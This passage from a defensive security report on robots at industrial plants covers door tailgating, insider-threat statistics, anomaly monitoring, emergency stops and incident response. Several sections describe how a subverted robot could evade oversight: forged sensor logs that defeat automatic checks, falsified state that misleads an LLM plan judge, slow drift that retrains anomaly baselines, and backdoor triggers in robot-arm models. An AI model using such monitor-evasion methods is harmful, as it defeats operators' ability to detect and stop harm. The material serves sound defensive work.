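A locked door also fails if someone opens it for a robot that has no pass. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would do this at two Harvard student residences. The outer doors opened only with a swipe card, and signs at the entrances discouraged residents from letting others in. Less than a week before the experiment, students had received an email warning them about thieves who followed people inside.

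The robot was a small wheeled TurtleBot. A hidden operator steered it and chose its words from a short script. When people approached, it asked them to let it in or, if it was already inside, to let it out. It could get through only if somebody held the door or pressed the button for wheelchair users. In another version, the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. The experiment involved 108 people in 72 trials.

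| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter with a delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The cookies made a large difference when people were alone. Many of those who met the plain robot said they didn't know what it was for, while almost everyone who met the one with cookies thought it was delivering them. The chemical plant's robot wouldn't need a disguise, because staff already know what it does. A technician who found it waiting outside the solvent store might assume its pass had failed and let it in.

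Booth and colleagues concluded that people were as likely to let the robot in as out, because the difference between 19% and 40% was not statistically significant. But with only 26 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

In 13 of the 15 trials where people said they had thought the robot might be a bomb, they helped it anyway. In the other trials, about half helped. This difference was not statistically significant either, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had had, which prompted them to list fears, but asked people who had refused only why they had refused. Even so, it is alarming that anyone held a door for something they suspected was a bomb. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with it.

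A robot that meets a refusal can wait for the next person. If each person walking alone has a 3 in 16 chance of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten will help is:

1 − (13 ÷ 16)¹⁰ = 87%

Waiting also increases the chance that somebody will raise the alarm. One student at Harvard ran to fetch the security guard, but the guard knew about the experiment and let the robot in.

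Wolfert and colleagues ran a similar test at a building in Ghent, Belgium, that houses a public library, a technology incubator and a research institute. Staff had strict instructions to let nobody into the secured sections. In 20 encounters, people let Pepper in eight times, ignored it eight times, and challenged and refused it four times. When it carried a pizza at lunchtime, staff let it in every time, in about a dozen encounters. The building resembles a plant more than a student residence does, but the researchers call the test a proof of concept and give few details. Kaspersky, which sells security software, also publicized the test in a press release, *Social exposure*.

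People also often fail to keep out other people. Booth and colleagues cite tests from 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Testers from the inspector general's office at the US Department of Transportation got into secure airport areas in 68% of their tests, and then boarded aircraft 117 times. In later tests at ten airports, when oversight was closer, the aviation regulator's testers got in unchallenged 40% of the time. All these tests predate the attacks of September 2001, and the testers used different methods from the robots, so the percentages do not show whether people trust robots more than strangers.

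The airport results suggest that staff can improve with repeated testing. The rule for robots can also be simpler than the one for colleagues. If a robot needs a person to open a door, it probably isn't allowed through, so staff should leave the door shut and call the control room. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may feel rude shutting a robot out, so managers should say explicitly that it is fine.

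### Lifts, docks and repairs

The robot may call the lift through a software link to the lift's controller. An unrestricted link would let it reach every floor. The link may also connect the robot to the building's automation system, which the IAEA lists as an example of a system accessible from outside. The plant should restrict the link to a few simple requests. The lift's own controller should refuse any floor the robot has no permission to visit, although a helpful passenger could still press the button for it.

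If the inspection robot's rounds take four hours a day, it spends the other 20 at its charging dock, where an outsider could use its microphones and cameras. A corridor outside the control room would therefore be a convenient but poor place for the dock. The dock should supply power but no data, and robots from different zones should not share it. A robot that never leaves a sensitive zone has to charge there, which is another reason to remove its microphones.

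Maintenance equipment can also connect zones by accident. A technician who uses the same laptop to service a robot in the yard and later a robot in a vital area might carry malicious software between them. The IAEA avoids this by assigning each service device to only one security level.

Sending the robot off site for repair takes its map and photographs out of the plant. The G1 has exposed connectors for testing its electronics, and someone in a workshop might use them to get into its computer without the radio. The plant should remove the storage before the robot leaves, because a subverted robot might falsely report that it had erased its files. The G1 uses a type of storage that manufacturers normally solder to the circuit board, so a plant with very sensitive photographs may have to repair the robot on site or destroy the board. A robot that has handled radioactive drums may be too contaminated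 to send off site.

A robot that comes back from repair may have new parts or different firmware, even if its serial number is the same. The IAEA treats equipment that arrives unannounced as contraband until someone has assessed its risk. A plant should likewise vet a loaned replacement, and re-vet a repaired robot, before either goes near hazardous areas.

The plant can do this only if the vendor lets it examine the robot. The IAEA has a separate category for equipment that an operator is not allowed to inspect, for example because a contract forbids it, and says such devices should be kept away from systems that need medium or higher protection. The robot could fall into that category if the vendor's warranty forbids opening the casing, so the operator should settle whether inspection is allowed before buying it.

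## Whether monitoring behaviour reveals a takeover

A subverted robot can do harm without leaving its zone or trying a door its pass doesn't open. The plant might still catch it by comparing what it does with what it is supposed to do. Supporters of the insider view expect odd behaviour to warn of serious harm, as it sometimes does with employees. The evidence on employees is weaker than the headline figures make it seem, but a plant can check a robot in ways it can't check a person.

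### Warning signs in people

The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 acts of computer sabotage that insiders committed in the United States between 1996 and 2002 (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005, *Insider Threat Study*). Before the sabotage, 80% of the insiders had drawn attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments with colleagues or poor work. Most (85%) held a grievance, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. In 31% of cases somebody else, usually a colleague, knew something about what the insider was planning or doing.

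An earlier report from the same project, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* (2004), found far fewer warning signs at banks and other financial firms. It covers 23 incidents involving 26 insiders. Only seven of the 26 (27%) were known to have shown behaviour that concerned a supervisor or colleague, but the researchers had this information for only 18 insiders, so the true share may be nearer 39%. The insiders had no common profile, and one was a respected salesman who committed credit card fraud after ten years of outstanding service.

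The two reports probably differ partly because of the cases they include. Keeney and colleagues left out incidents in which the main motive was money, so many of the people in their sample were angry, and 59% were former employees. Most of the insiders at the financial firms wanted money and had good reason to avoid attention. Neither sample is a good guide to a chemical or nuclear plant. None of the sabotage cases came from the chemical or energy industries, and nearly two thirds came from information technology and telecommunications.

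A larger problem is that both studies looked only at known insiders. Neither had a comparison group of honest employees, and the value of a warning sign depends on how often honest employees show it too:

strength of a sign = share of insiders who show it ÷ share of other staff who show it

Of the saboteurs, 80% had been late, argued or done poor work, but the value of this as a warning sign depends on how many honest staff had done the same. If 10% had, the sign would be eight times as common among saboteurs, whereas at 80% it would not help to tell the two groups apart. Hindsight may also have inflated the figure for saboteurs. The researchers traced each case backwards from the harm, partly by interviewing investigators and the employer, and people may remember a convicted colleague's bad temper more readily than anyone else's.

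The FBI learned how much a comparison group matters when it tried to predict which employees would become insider threats. Its tool did worse than random guessing, according to Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013). Kate Randal, an FBI analyst, blamed bad science and said that much of the research on insiders used data only from the guilty. When the FBI compared known insiders with staff it assumed to be honest, disgruntlement and workplace problems were less informative than expected. Stress from a divorce, difficulty working in a team and retaliatory behaviour distinguished the two groups better, though Dark Reading gives no figures for how much better.

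### Why most alerts are false

AI tools can examine far more data about employees than a supervisor can, but they don't solve this problem. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a review of such tools for nuclear sites by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, concludes that AI "should not be used for prediction of insider threat", because insiders are rare, data are sparse and false accusations are damaging. It accepts AI as a source of information for trained staff, who then make the decision. The tools are also hard to test, because there are so few real cases that developers have to use substitute measures, which may not reflect how the tools perform in practice.

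Baweja and colleagues cite an experiment in which an algorithm detected anomalies in a simulated research reactor with 99% accuracy. But they warn that even high accuracy can fail when the thing being sought is rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are insiders, and its tool flags 90% of insiders and 5% of everyone else:

real alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts: 4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 250

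share of alerts that are real: 4.5 ÷ 254 = 1.8%

Fewer than 2 in 100 of the tool's alerts are real, although it finds nearly every insider. A much better tool, which flagged 99% of insiders and 1% of other staff, would still raise about ten false alerts for every real one.

The same arithmetic applies to robots. Suppose a fleet carries out 10,000 missions a year, an outsider subverts one of them, and the monitoring system detects 95% of subverted missions.

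| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 100 | 1 |
| Expected real alerts a year | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

At the lower rate, staff could treat every alert as a probable attack. But the plant would have trouble confirming that it had achieved this rate. To be 95% confident that false alarms occurred in no more than 0.01% of normal missions, it would need about 30,000 normal missions without a false alarm (3 ÷ 0.0001). This fleet would take three years to complete that many, and the vendor would probably change the software several times in that time.

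However, the higher rate may be tolerable for a robot. A hundred false alarms a year is about two a week, and a technician can hold a robot at its dock for an hour without accusing anyone. The company with 5,000 staff, by contrast, would have to investigate about 250 innocent people. The main problem with false alarms about a robot is that staff get used to dismissing them, which Baweja and colleagues call alert fatigue.

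### What makes a robot easier to monitor

An inspection robot has a narrower routine than most employees. Patrick Reidy, then the FBI's chief information security officer, advised employers to collect at least six months of normal data before looking for anomalies. A robot that makes four rounds a day completes about 720 rounds in that time, all on the same route. But if the vendor updates the robot's software every month, only about 120 of those rounds use any one version. After an update, the plant could keep its baseline for the route and timings but might need a new one for how the robot moves.

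A takeover becomes harder to detect from behaviour as the robot becomes more versatile. A humanoid that fetches tools one day and handles drums the next has a much broader range of normal behaviour, so an outsider controlling it can do more without its actions looking unusual.

Robots also keep detailed logs. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues noted in 2018 that most record events such as switching on and off, and some record the removal of a part. They recommend checking these logs for signs of tampering. For example, a restart when nobody was on shift would be worth investigating. A tamper-evident seal on the casing also helps, but an intruder may go undetected until someone inspects it.

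A plant can also test whether a robot's readings agree with physics. The turning force from an electric motor is roughly proportional to the current it draws:

torque = current × torque constant × gear ratio

Suppose the robot's wrist motor produces 0.1 newton metres per amp and its gears multiply this by 100. If friction is ignored, turning a valve that needs 30 newton metres takes:

30 ÷ (0.1 × 100) = 3 amps

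Operators can check a robot's assigned task, commands and sensor readings against each other, which they can't do with an employee's account of the morning. If the robot's job was to photograph a gauge but its wrist drew 3 amps for several seconds, somebody should find out what it was turning. The reported speed of a joint should match the change in its position, and a command to fold the arm should be followed by the movements that fold it.

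### Detecting faults and detecting intruders

Much of the research on monitoring robots concerns breakdowns, which differ from attacks. *FactoryNet* (2026) describes a large dataset of sensor readings from industrial machines with faults that researchers introduced on purpose, including missing screws, damaged threads, a gripper that drops its load and a cable dragging along the arm. A detector trained on such examples might be excellent at spotting a worn gripper but might not react to one in perfect condition that was opening the wrong valve.

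*Progress Probes P²* (2026) has a similar limitation for this purpose. It describes a monitor that uses the internal activity of a robot's AI model to predict whether the robot will fail at its task, and it counts an alarm as false if the robot goes on to succeed. That is sensible for catching accidents such as a dropped cup, but an outsider who has taken control may want the robot to succeed at what it is doing. Other work addresses attacks directly, such as *TMT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors while a robot is running.

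*Securing Swarms* (2025) reports that there has been little work on intrusion detection for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, partly because few datasets of attacks on it exist. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), detectors built for other machines may also produce many more false alarms or miss more attacks on four-legged robots, such as the inspection robot. Developers of detectors for four-legged robots would need recordings of them climbing stairs, recovering from slips and switching between autonomous and remote control. A plant should therefore ask a vendor for results from the same kind of robot doing the same kind of work.

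### Checking the plan before the robot acts

Another approach is to check the plan before the robot moves. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence in which a second language model judges whether a plan is malicious. In the simplest version, the judge reads the whole plan at once. In the full version, the system removes irrelevant objects from its description of the surroundings, then has the judge consider one action at a time and updates the description after each. This should help the judge detect harm that depends on earlier steps, such as serving a guest a cup that held bleach six steps before.

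The researchers took 750 household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into them, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They tested six language models as judges and reported two measures:

precision = malicious plans flagged ÷ all plans flagged

recall = malicious plans flagged ÷ all malicious plans

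When the models judged the whole plan at once, their precision was 90% to 96%, but their recall ranged from 51% to 96%, so the weakest judge missed about half of the malicious plans. Checking plans step by step substantially improved recall for the three weaker models but reduced precision for the three stronger ones.

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
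|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

The stronger models became too suspicious when they saw one action at a time. They flagged a robot for approaching a bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. All six models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

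Precision would be much lower in a real plant, where almost every plan is harmless. If half the plans in the test had been malicious, Grok-3-mini's results for whole plans would imply a false-alarm rate of about 7%. At that rate, the fleet with 10,000 missions a year would have about 730 false alarms a year.

The judge would also need to know more about the plant than a household judge needs to know about a kitchen. A language model can learn from ordinary text that forks don't belong in microwaves, but it can learn that valve three is holding back solvent today only from the plant's own records. Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy and can access the current state of the robot's surroundings. An outsider could mislead the judge by falsifying that information, or call the robot's skills directly, which would leave the judge no plan to check. The method is most promising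 against a false notice or a backdoored planner, provided the notice doesn't also fool the judge.

### When an intruder controls the record

Detailed logs are useful only if they are accurate, and an outsider with full control of a robot can falsify them. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the computer worm Stuxnet gave industrial controllers harmful commands while replaying normal readings to operators. It also cites a 2017 demonstration in which researchers hacked an industrial robot and altered its interface and logs so that operators would think nothing was wrong.

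*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) gives a recent measure of how convincing forged readings can be. In every test, the researchers made a robot carry out unauthorised actions while the operator's screen showed it doing its normal job. They then tried the forged data against four automatic checks, which missed between 87% and 100% of the attacks. The check that missed them all tested whether reported speeds matched reported positions. Even if the four checks had failed independently of one another, using them together would have caught only:

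1 − (0.98 × 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.87) = 19%

Checking a robot's readings against physics, such as by comparing current with torque, can reveal a takeover if the intruder controls the arm but not the software that reports on it. An intruder who controls both can supply figures that agree with each other, which greatly weakens the case for these checks.

The plant can preserve some of the evidence by copying each log entry to its own server as soon as the robot writes it. An intruder then can't erase entries from before the takeover, which might include an unexpected login or a software change. Later entries may still be false. The plant should also treat missing entries as suspicious, since an intruder who can't forge the log may stop it.

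### An independent camera

The alternative is to measure the robot's movement with something the robot doesn't control. Aftabi and colleagues pointed an overhead camera at a robot arm that was assembling and dismantling a model rocket. Their software, ViSTR-GP, estimates the angle of each of the arm's six joints from the picture and compares it with the angle the robot reports:

difference = reported angle − angle estimated from the camera

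The camera's estimates were wrong by about 2 degrees on average, so some difference was normal. The researchers recorded ten ordinary cycles to learn how large the differences usually were at each point in the cycle, and how errors in different joints varied together. The software combined the six differences into a single score for each video frame and raised an alarm if the score was unusually high.

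To test ViSTR-GP, the researchers replayed readings from a normal cycle while the arm actually stopped 5, 1, 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres too low. ViSTR-GP raised alarms sooner and more often than three simpler methods at every distance. Its advantage was greatest for the smallest shifts, which people could hardly see but which triggered frequent alarms almost immediately. This is good evidence that an independent sensor can expose forged readings that look normal.

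The false alarms need more work before a plant could rely on the method. The researchers set the limit so that about 0.5% of normal frames would trigger an alarm, and each cycle had about 634 frames:

634 × 0.005 ≈ 3 false alarms per cycle

A cycle lasted about 21 seconds, so a camera running for an hour would produce about 540 false alarms. A plant could choose to respond only when several frames in a row looked suspicious, but it would then have to measure how many attacks this rule missed.

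The experiment also used one fixed arm repeating one job in front of a fixed camera. A walking robot turns round, goes behind pipes and moves in and out of view. The plant could reserve this kind of monitoring for a few places where the robot always does the same thing, such as at the valves in the solvent store.

### Sudden takeovers and ordinary-looking harm

Some saboteurs in the Secret Service and CERT research acted through another person's account or one they had secretly created, much as an outsider who takes over a robot uses its access. Keeney and colleagues found that insiders compromised an account in 60% of the sabotage cases. In 92% of those, the account had shown no suspicious activity before the attack. A subverted robot may likewise show nothing suspicious until it does harm.

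Most of the other warning signs in the sabotage cases depended on the insider's feelings, which a robot doesn't have.

| Sign or motive | Share of sabotage cases | Counterpart in a subverted robot |
|---|---|---|
| A triggering event, such as dismissal | 92% | None |
| A grievance | 85% | None |
| A desire for revenge | 84% | None |
| Colleagues saw the insider as disgruntled | 57% | None |
| The insider complained or spoke of causing harm | 58% | None |
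| Lateness, arguments or poor work | 80% | Late or failed rounds, though faults also cause these |
| Technical preparation, such as planting hidden software | 27% | New accounts, altered software or changed settings |

A robot also has nothing equivalent to money troubles, a desire for respect or stress from a divorce, although these remain relevant to the people who look after it.

Technical preparation is the most useful sign that carries over. An intruder often has to log in, add an account or replace a file before the robot does anything unusual, and the plant may have a record of it. This supports the equipment view's prediction that changes in software, settings and commands reveal a takeover earlier than behaviour does, although none of these studies compared the two kinds of monitoring on the same attacks. But a false notice on the wall leaves the robot's software and accounts unchanged,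 so the first sign of trouble may be the planner's decision to open the valve.

Even the harmful act may look ordinary. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes attacks on two models of robot arm that sorted objects by colour or put machine parts into boxes. A hidden trigger made the arm put an object in the wrong place with physically normal movements. For each arm and task, both the ordinary job and the attack succeeded in at least eight of ten trials. A monitor that looked for jerky movement or excessive force would probably have missed the attacks.

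Human insiders present the same difficulty. At the financial firms, 87% of incidents involved only simple, legitimate commands. Reidy said that none of the espionage cases the FBI reviewed from the previous 20 years had required hacking tools. In such cases, monitoring has to establish whether an action was appropriate at the time.

An outsider could also change the robot's routine slowly. If the robot stopped outside the solvent store for five seconds longer each day, a system that continually relearned normal behaviour might eventually classify a stop of several minutes as normal. The plant can prevent this by comparing each round with the schedule a supervisor approved, instead of with last week's rounds.

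### Comparing the robot's report with the plant's records

The most reliable monitoring uses evidence that the robot can't alter. A chemical plant already collects a lot of this evidence for other reasons.

| The robot's report | The plant's own evidence | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| It followed the approved route | Door readers and fixed cameras | Detours between them |
| It left the valves alone | Valve position switches, flow meters and tank levels | Valves without instruments |
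| It sent only the scheduled recordings | The amount and destination of its traffic at the network gateway | Traffic over a mobile modem, and the contents of encrypted files |
| It received only the scheduled orders | The gateway's record of connections to the robot | Bluetooth connections, and notices on the wall |

Door records can show an unexplained delay even without camera footage. Suppose the exit from the pump house is 60 metres from the solvent store, and the robot walks at one metre per second. The trip should take about a minute. If the door readers show that it took five, four minutes are unaccounted for, whatever the robot's own log contains. There may be an innocent reason, such as a technician blocking the corridor with a trolley, and a guard could check the nearest camera to find out.

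Network traffic can reveal that someone is using the robot to take images out of the plant. If the robot normally uploads two gigabytes of pictures after each round and one day uploads six, the plant can detect the increase without decrypting anything. This check works better against continuous filming than against the theft of a few photographs, which could stay within the usual range.

These records are independent only if the plant keeps them outside the vendor's cloud service. Comparing the inspection robot with others in its fleet is less reliable, because if an outsider subverted every robot in the same way, none would look unusual.

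Valve sensors detect the act itself, so they may give very little warning. If the robot opens a valve in three seconds, the position switch will trigger an alarm when solvent is already moving. The door reader might give the control room a minute's warning that the robot was somewhere it shouldn't be, and a rejected command or an unexpected login might give more. The plant should look for the earliest of these signs and use the later ones to confirm what happened.

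Staff can also notice what sensors miss. People outside the security team detected 71% of the sabotage incidents that Keeney and colleagues studied, and customers spotted at least 35% of those at the financial firms. A technician who passes the robot every day may well notice that something is wrong, but only if they have some idea of what it should be doing. If the day's approved rounds were posted on the door of the solvent store, for example, anyone could see that the robot wasn't due there until four o'clock.

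## Stopping, investigating and deterring

Suppose a technician sees the inspection robot outside the solvent store at two o'clock, two hours before its next approved round. If it were an unfamiliar person, the technician could ask what they were doing there, and the question alone might stop them. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to stop when challenged, for fear of being identified.

An outsider who controls the robot has much less to fear, since they may be in another country and lose nothing if the technician recognises the robot. A spoken order to stop might work if the outsider has only misled the planner with a false notice, because the planner may still obey staff. It won't work against someone with root access. The technician can't tell which has happened, and shouldn't block a heavy machine's path to test this. The IAEA advises responding to a violent insider as if to an external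 attacker, which is also the safer way to treat a robot that ignores an order to stop.

### Deterring the outsider

The IAEA also relies on the threat of discipline or prosecution to discourage insiders, and on good working conditions to keep them loyal. Neither measure affects a robot. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring outsiders instead, by persuading hostile states and criminals that any attempt to manipulate an AI system would be "thwarted and called out".

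An outsider who weighs up the costs will attack if:

chance of success × gain > chance of punishment × penalty + cost of the attack

If the attacker is abroad and unknown, the chance of punishment may be close to zero, so even a severe penalty has little effect. The plant can still make the attack less likely to succeed and more expensive. But sharing keys or software across a fleet lowers the cost per plant, because the same attack can work at many plants. An attack that costs $100,000 to develop and works at 50 plants costs $2,000 per plant.

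Punishment is a more credible threat to anyone who helps the outsider on site, such as a visitor who puts up a false notice or a technician who takes money to leave Bluetooth on. The police can find these people, and a visible camera by the robot's dock might deter them.

### How far a robot gets in 30 seconds

The inspection robot normally walks at one metre per second, but an outsider might make it hurry. Suppose it walks at 1.5 metres per second while the control room spends 30 seconds checking a camera and phoning a supervisor:

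1.5 × 30 = 45 metres

That is three quarters of the way from the pump house to the solvent store.

The stop itself can be much faster. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a stop system they built at Siemens for a Unitree G1 EDU. If someone crosses a light beam at the edge of the robot's work area, the robot should be standing still within about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. At 1.5 metres per second, it would cover about 1.7 metres in that time.

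Most of the delay therefore comes from people deciding what to do. A plant would gain more by letting any employee stop the robot without asking permission than by buying a faster stop system. A lower speed limit also helps, if the safety controller enforces it independently. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot would cover only 15 metres in the same 30 seconds.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

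An emergency stop on a conventional machine cuts the power, which works even if an outsider controls the software. But cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall over. Four-legged robots are steadier, though Rainbow Robotics warns in the manual for its RBQ robot that the legs don't lock when the power goes off, so the robot can slide or roll on slopes, stairs and slippery floors. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites research in which uncontrolled falls ended at about three times the speed of a controlled descent, and therefore with about nine times the kinetic energy.

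The alternative is to keep the power on while the robot brings itself to a safe posture. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define that posture for a humanoid as standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised beside the body. They trained a monitor to estimate, from moment to moment:

V = probability of reaching the safe posture in time without a fall or a forbidden collision

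If V falls below a chosen limit, the monitor starts the stop while the robot can still stop safely. The stop will still sometimes fail. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a similar method brought a simulated G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from the other 6,500 or so. In some states, such as a fast run, a controlled fall may be safer than trying to stay upright.

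These methods depend on the robot's own software, which an outsider may control. In the system that Ding and colleagues built, certified equipment detects the danger and sends the stop command, but an ordinary computer on the robot relays it to Unitree's balancing software. They were studying faults rather than attacks, but an intruder with root access to that computer could presumably discard the command.

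A plant could combine the two kinds of stop. The control room would first request a controlled stop and then, if the robot was still moving two seconds later, cut the motor power through a separate receiver that the robot's computer can't override. Two seconds looks reasonable for the G1 EDU, which came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials where Ding and colleagues interrupted its communications. But 12 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%, so the power cut is still necessary.

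The inspection robot is safest lying on the floor, where it can lose power without falling. A humanoid has no equally simple option. If it works on stairs above people, or carries containers that would burst when dropped, cutting the power could cause the accident the plant is trying to prevent. A wheeled robot or a fixed camera would be a better choice in those situations.

### Isolating the robot and preserving evidence

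Once the robot is lying by the solvent-store door with its motors off, the control room should cancel its door pass, lock the nearby valves and disable the vendor's account. It should also change every password stored on the robot, since the intruder may have copied them.

Cancelling a robot's access doesn't always work. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that in 2022 Deng and colleagues found a flaw in the security system for ROS 2, a robot software framework. A compromised part of the robot's software could keep its access after an administrator revoked its certificate. The plant should check that the revoked pass and certificate no longer work.

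The next step is to cut the robot's radio links. According to the survey, cutting communications abruptly may make a moving robot fall, so it is better to wait until the robot is down, unless nothing else will stop it. Blocking the robot from the plant's Wi-Fi leaves its Bluetooth and any mobile modem working, so staff would have to unplug those or put the robot in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. Even then, a program the intruder has already installed could keep running, so the motors should stay off.

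Switching off the computer as well would stop that program but could destroy evidence, because some traces of an attack exist only in working memory, which is lost when the power goes off. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) lists a 2018 tool for extracting evidence from the memory of robots that use the Robot Operating System, the family that includes ROS 2. If the motors and the computer have separate power circuits, an investigator can copy the memory while the robot lies still. If they share a circuit, the plant has to accept losing that evidence, because stopping the robot matters more.

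The investigator should also copy the robot's storage and the plant's door, camera and network records. All the clocks need to agree, because a genuine log can look forged if the robot's clock is four minutes slow.

*CAI* (2025) presents an AI tool for security testing that searched the software of a MiR-100, a wheeled industrial robot, and found signs that an attacker had disabled its protective stop zones. The search was part of a security assessment, so the finding is not evidence of a real crime. But it is a good reason to check a suspect robot's safety settings as well as look for malicious programs.

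The investigation has to extend beyond the robot. The IAEA warns that an insider may carry out a plan in several separate acts, or do one thing and wait to see whether anybody notices. If the last thorough inspection was 30 days ago and the robot makes four rounds a day, its last 120 rounds are suspect, and someone should inspect the valves and other equipment it could have reached during those rounds.

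### One alert, many robots

If an outsider has used a shared key to take over one robot, every robot with that key is suspect. The IAEA warns that physical delay doesn't help much against remote access, so it wants operators to emphasise prevention, detection and response for computer systems. Locking four robots in four separate buildings would slow down a saboteur on foot, but an intruder in the fleet management service could command all four at once.

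*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* proposes that an infection should reach at most one other robot within 30 seconds, and that the network should isolate a suspect robot within ten seconds of detection. It says current fleets have no coordinated way to quarantine robots. It estimates that Unitree's 2025 Bluetooth flaw allowed 0.1 to 0.5 attempts per second, or 3 to 15 in 30 seconds. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the published demonstration of the flaw just rebooted a robot.

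Automated defences might be fast enough. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes an AI defender that contained an attack on a G1 in under eight seconds, partly by changing the keys for the whole fleet. But the paper promotes that defender as a product and calls the timings illustrative. A simpler first step is a single control that holds every robot of one type and doesn't depend on the vendor's cloud.

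Stopping the whole fleet for every alert would lose a lot of working time. Suppose a fleet of 20 robots has 100 false alarms a year and each check takes an hour. Stopping only the suspect robot would lose 100 robot-hours a year, while stopping all 20 would lose 2,000. The response should therefore depend on what the plant's staff know.

| What the plant knows | The suspect robot | Other robots of the same type |
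|---|---|---|
| It is late or off its route | Stop it and check why | Keep them working, but away from hazardous areas |
| Someone has changed its software, accounts or settings | Stop and isolate it | Park and disconnect them until staff have checked for the same change |
| An outsider has misused a shared key, an update or the vendor's cloud | Stop and isolate it | Stop them all, and warn the maker and other sites |
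| A false notice or work order has misled it | Stop it and keep the notice as evidence | Pause any job that relies on similar instructions |

A false stop also interrupts inspections, so staff have to walk the robot's rounds or a leak may go unnoticed. An outsider might cause a stop to interrupt inspections, and could do so directly on a Vision 60 through its unprotected administration page. The IAEA warns that an insider might report a fictitious emergency to draw attention away from the real attack, so somebody should keep watching the rest of the plant while other staff deal with the robot.

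### Returning the robot to service

The plant should reinstall the robot's software from a trusted copy. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* recommends an offline archive of firmware known to be good, and the IAEA says recovery files should be kept in a separate area with controlled access. Replacing the robot's storage or loading the software by cable is safest, because a compromised robot could report an update it never installed.

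A clean copy may still contain the flaw that let the intruder in. Anyone who restored a G1 EDU in August 2026 could have had this problem, since The Hacker News could find no confirmed fix at the time. The archive also doesn't help if the planner already had a backdoor when the plant bought it.

Rainbow Robotics tells users to find and remove the cause of an emergency stop before operating the robot again. After a suspected takeover, that means closing the route the outsider used and repeating the tests done when the robot was new. The robot could then spend a week reading gauges in low-risk areas before it goes back to the solvent store. If nobody can find the cause, the robot should stay out of hazardous areas, or the plant should replace it with a model that doesn't share its software.

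An employer could not treat a person like this. The IAEA suggests temporarily reducing an employee's access if new doubts arise about their trustworthiness, but a long suspension without proof could be unfair or unlawful. But an employee can explain what happened or name their recruiter, while the robot's files may lead investigators only to a stolen account.

### Who is responsible, and who needs to know

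Ding and colleagues built a work area with a Siemens safety controller, a SICK light curtain and a Unitree robot. If the robot failed to stop, it could be unclear who was responsible. Siemens might show that its controller had sent the stop command, and Unitree might answer that it had never certified its balancing software for that purpose.

The contract should assign responsibilities before the robot arrives. A sensible division would make the operator responsible for the robot's permissions and for deciding when to stop it, the integrator for ensuring that the stop system works with all the parts together, and the maker for flaws, keys, updates and the records in its cloud. The contract should also set a deadline for the maker to hand over those records, since an investigator may need them within hours.

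New EU rules require makers to report in stages, with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days, according to *Certifying Ghosts*. The paper argues that even these deadlines may be too slow. In a collection of 3,549 software flaws with known exploits, the median time between disclosure and exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The collection leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, so it exaggerates the danger of a typical flaw. Even so, a plant shouldn't wait for an official warning before protecting its other robots. It should also tell the maker about an attack immediately, because the maker may have no other way to learn of it.

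The plant may have to inform its own regulator too, depending on its country and industry. The IAEA suggests that states require nuclear operators to report attempted malicious acts as well as completed ones, so that other operators can learn from them. An incident should therefore be reportable even if someone stopped the robot just before it reached the valve.

None of this can start until somebody reports a problem. The IAEA says employees should be able to report unusual activity without fear of discipline. At the chemical plant, this means a technician who stops the robot over a false alarm should get thanks rather than a complaint about the missed round. Admitting to having left its Bluetooth on should also be easier than hiding it. It would help to print a phone number on the robot and to tell the person who reported the problem what the check found.

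Staff also need practice. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* recommends discussing imaginary incidents and running controlled field tests, but published results from such exercises are hard to find. The 12 trials by Ding and colleagues come close, though they tested the equipment, not the people. A plant could run its own drill by sending the robot somewhere it isn't due and timing how long staff take to stop it. Another drill could assume that an intruder has taken over the vendor's cloud, so staff have to control the fleet without it.
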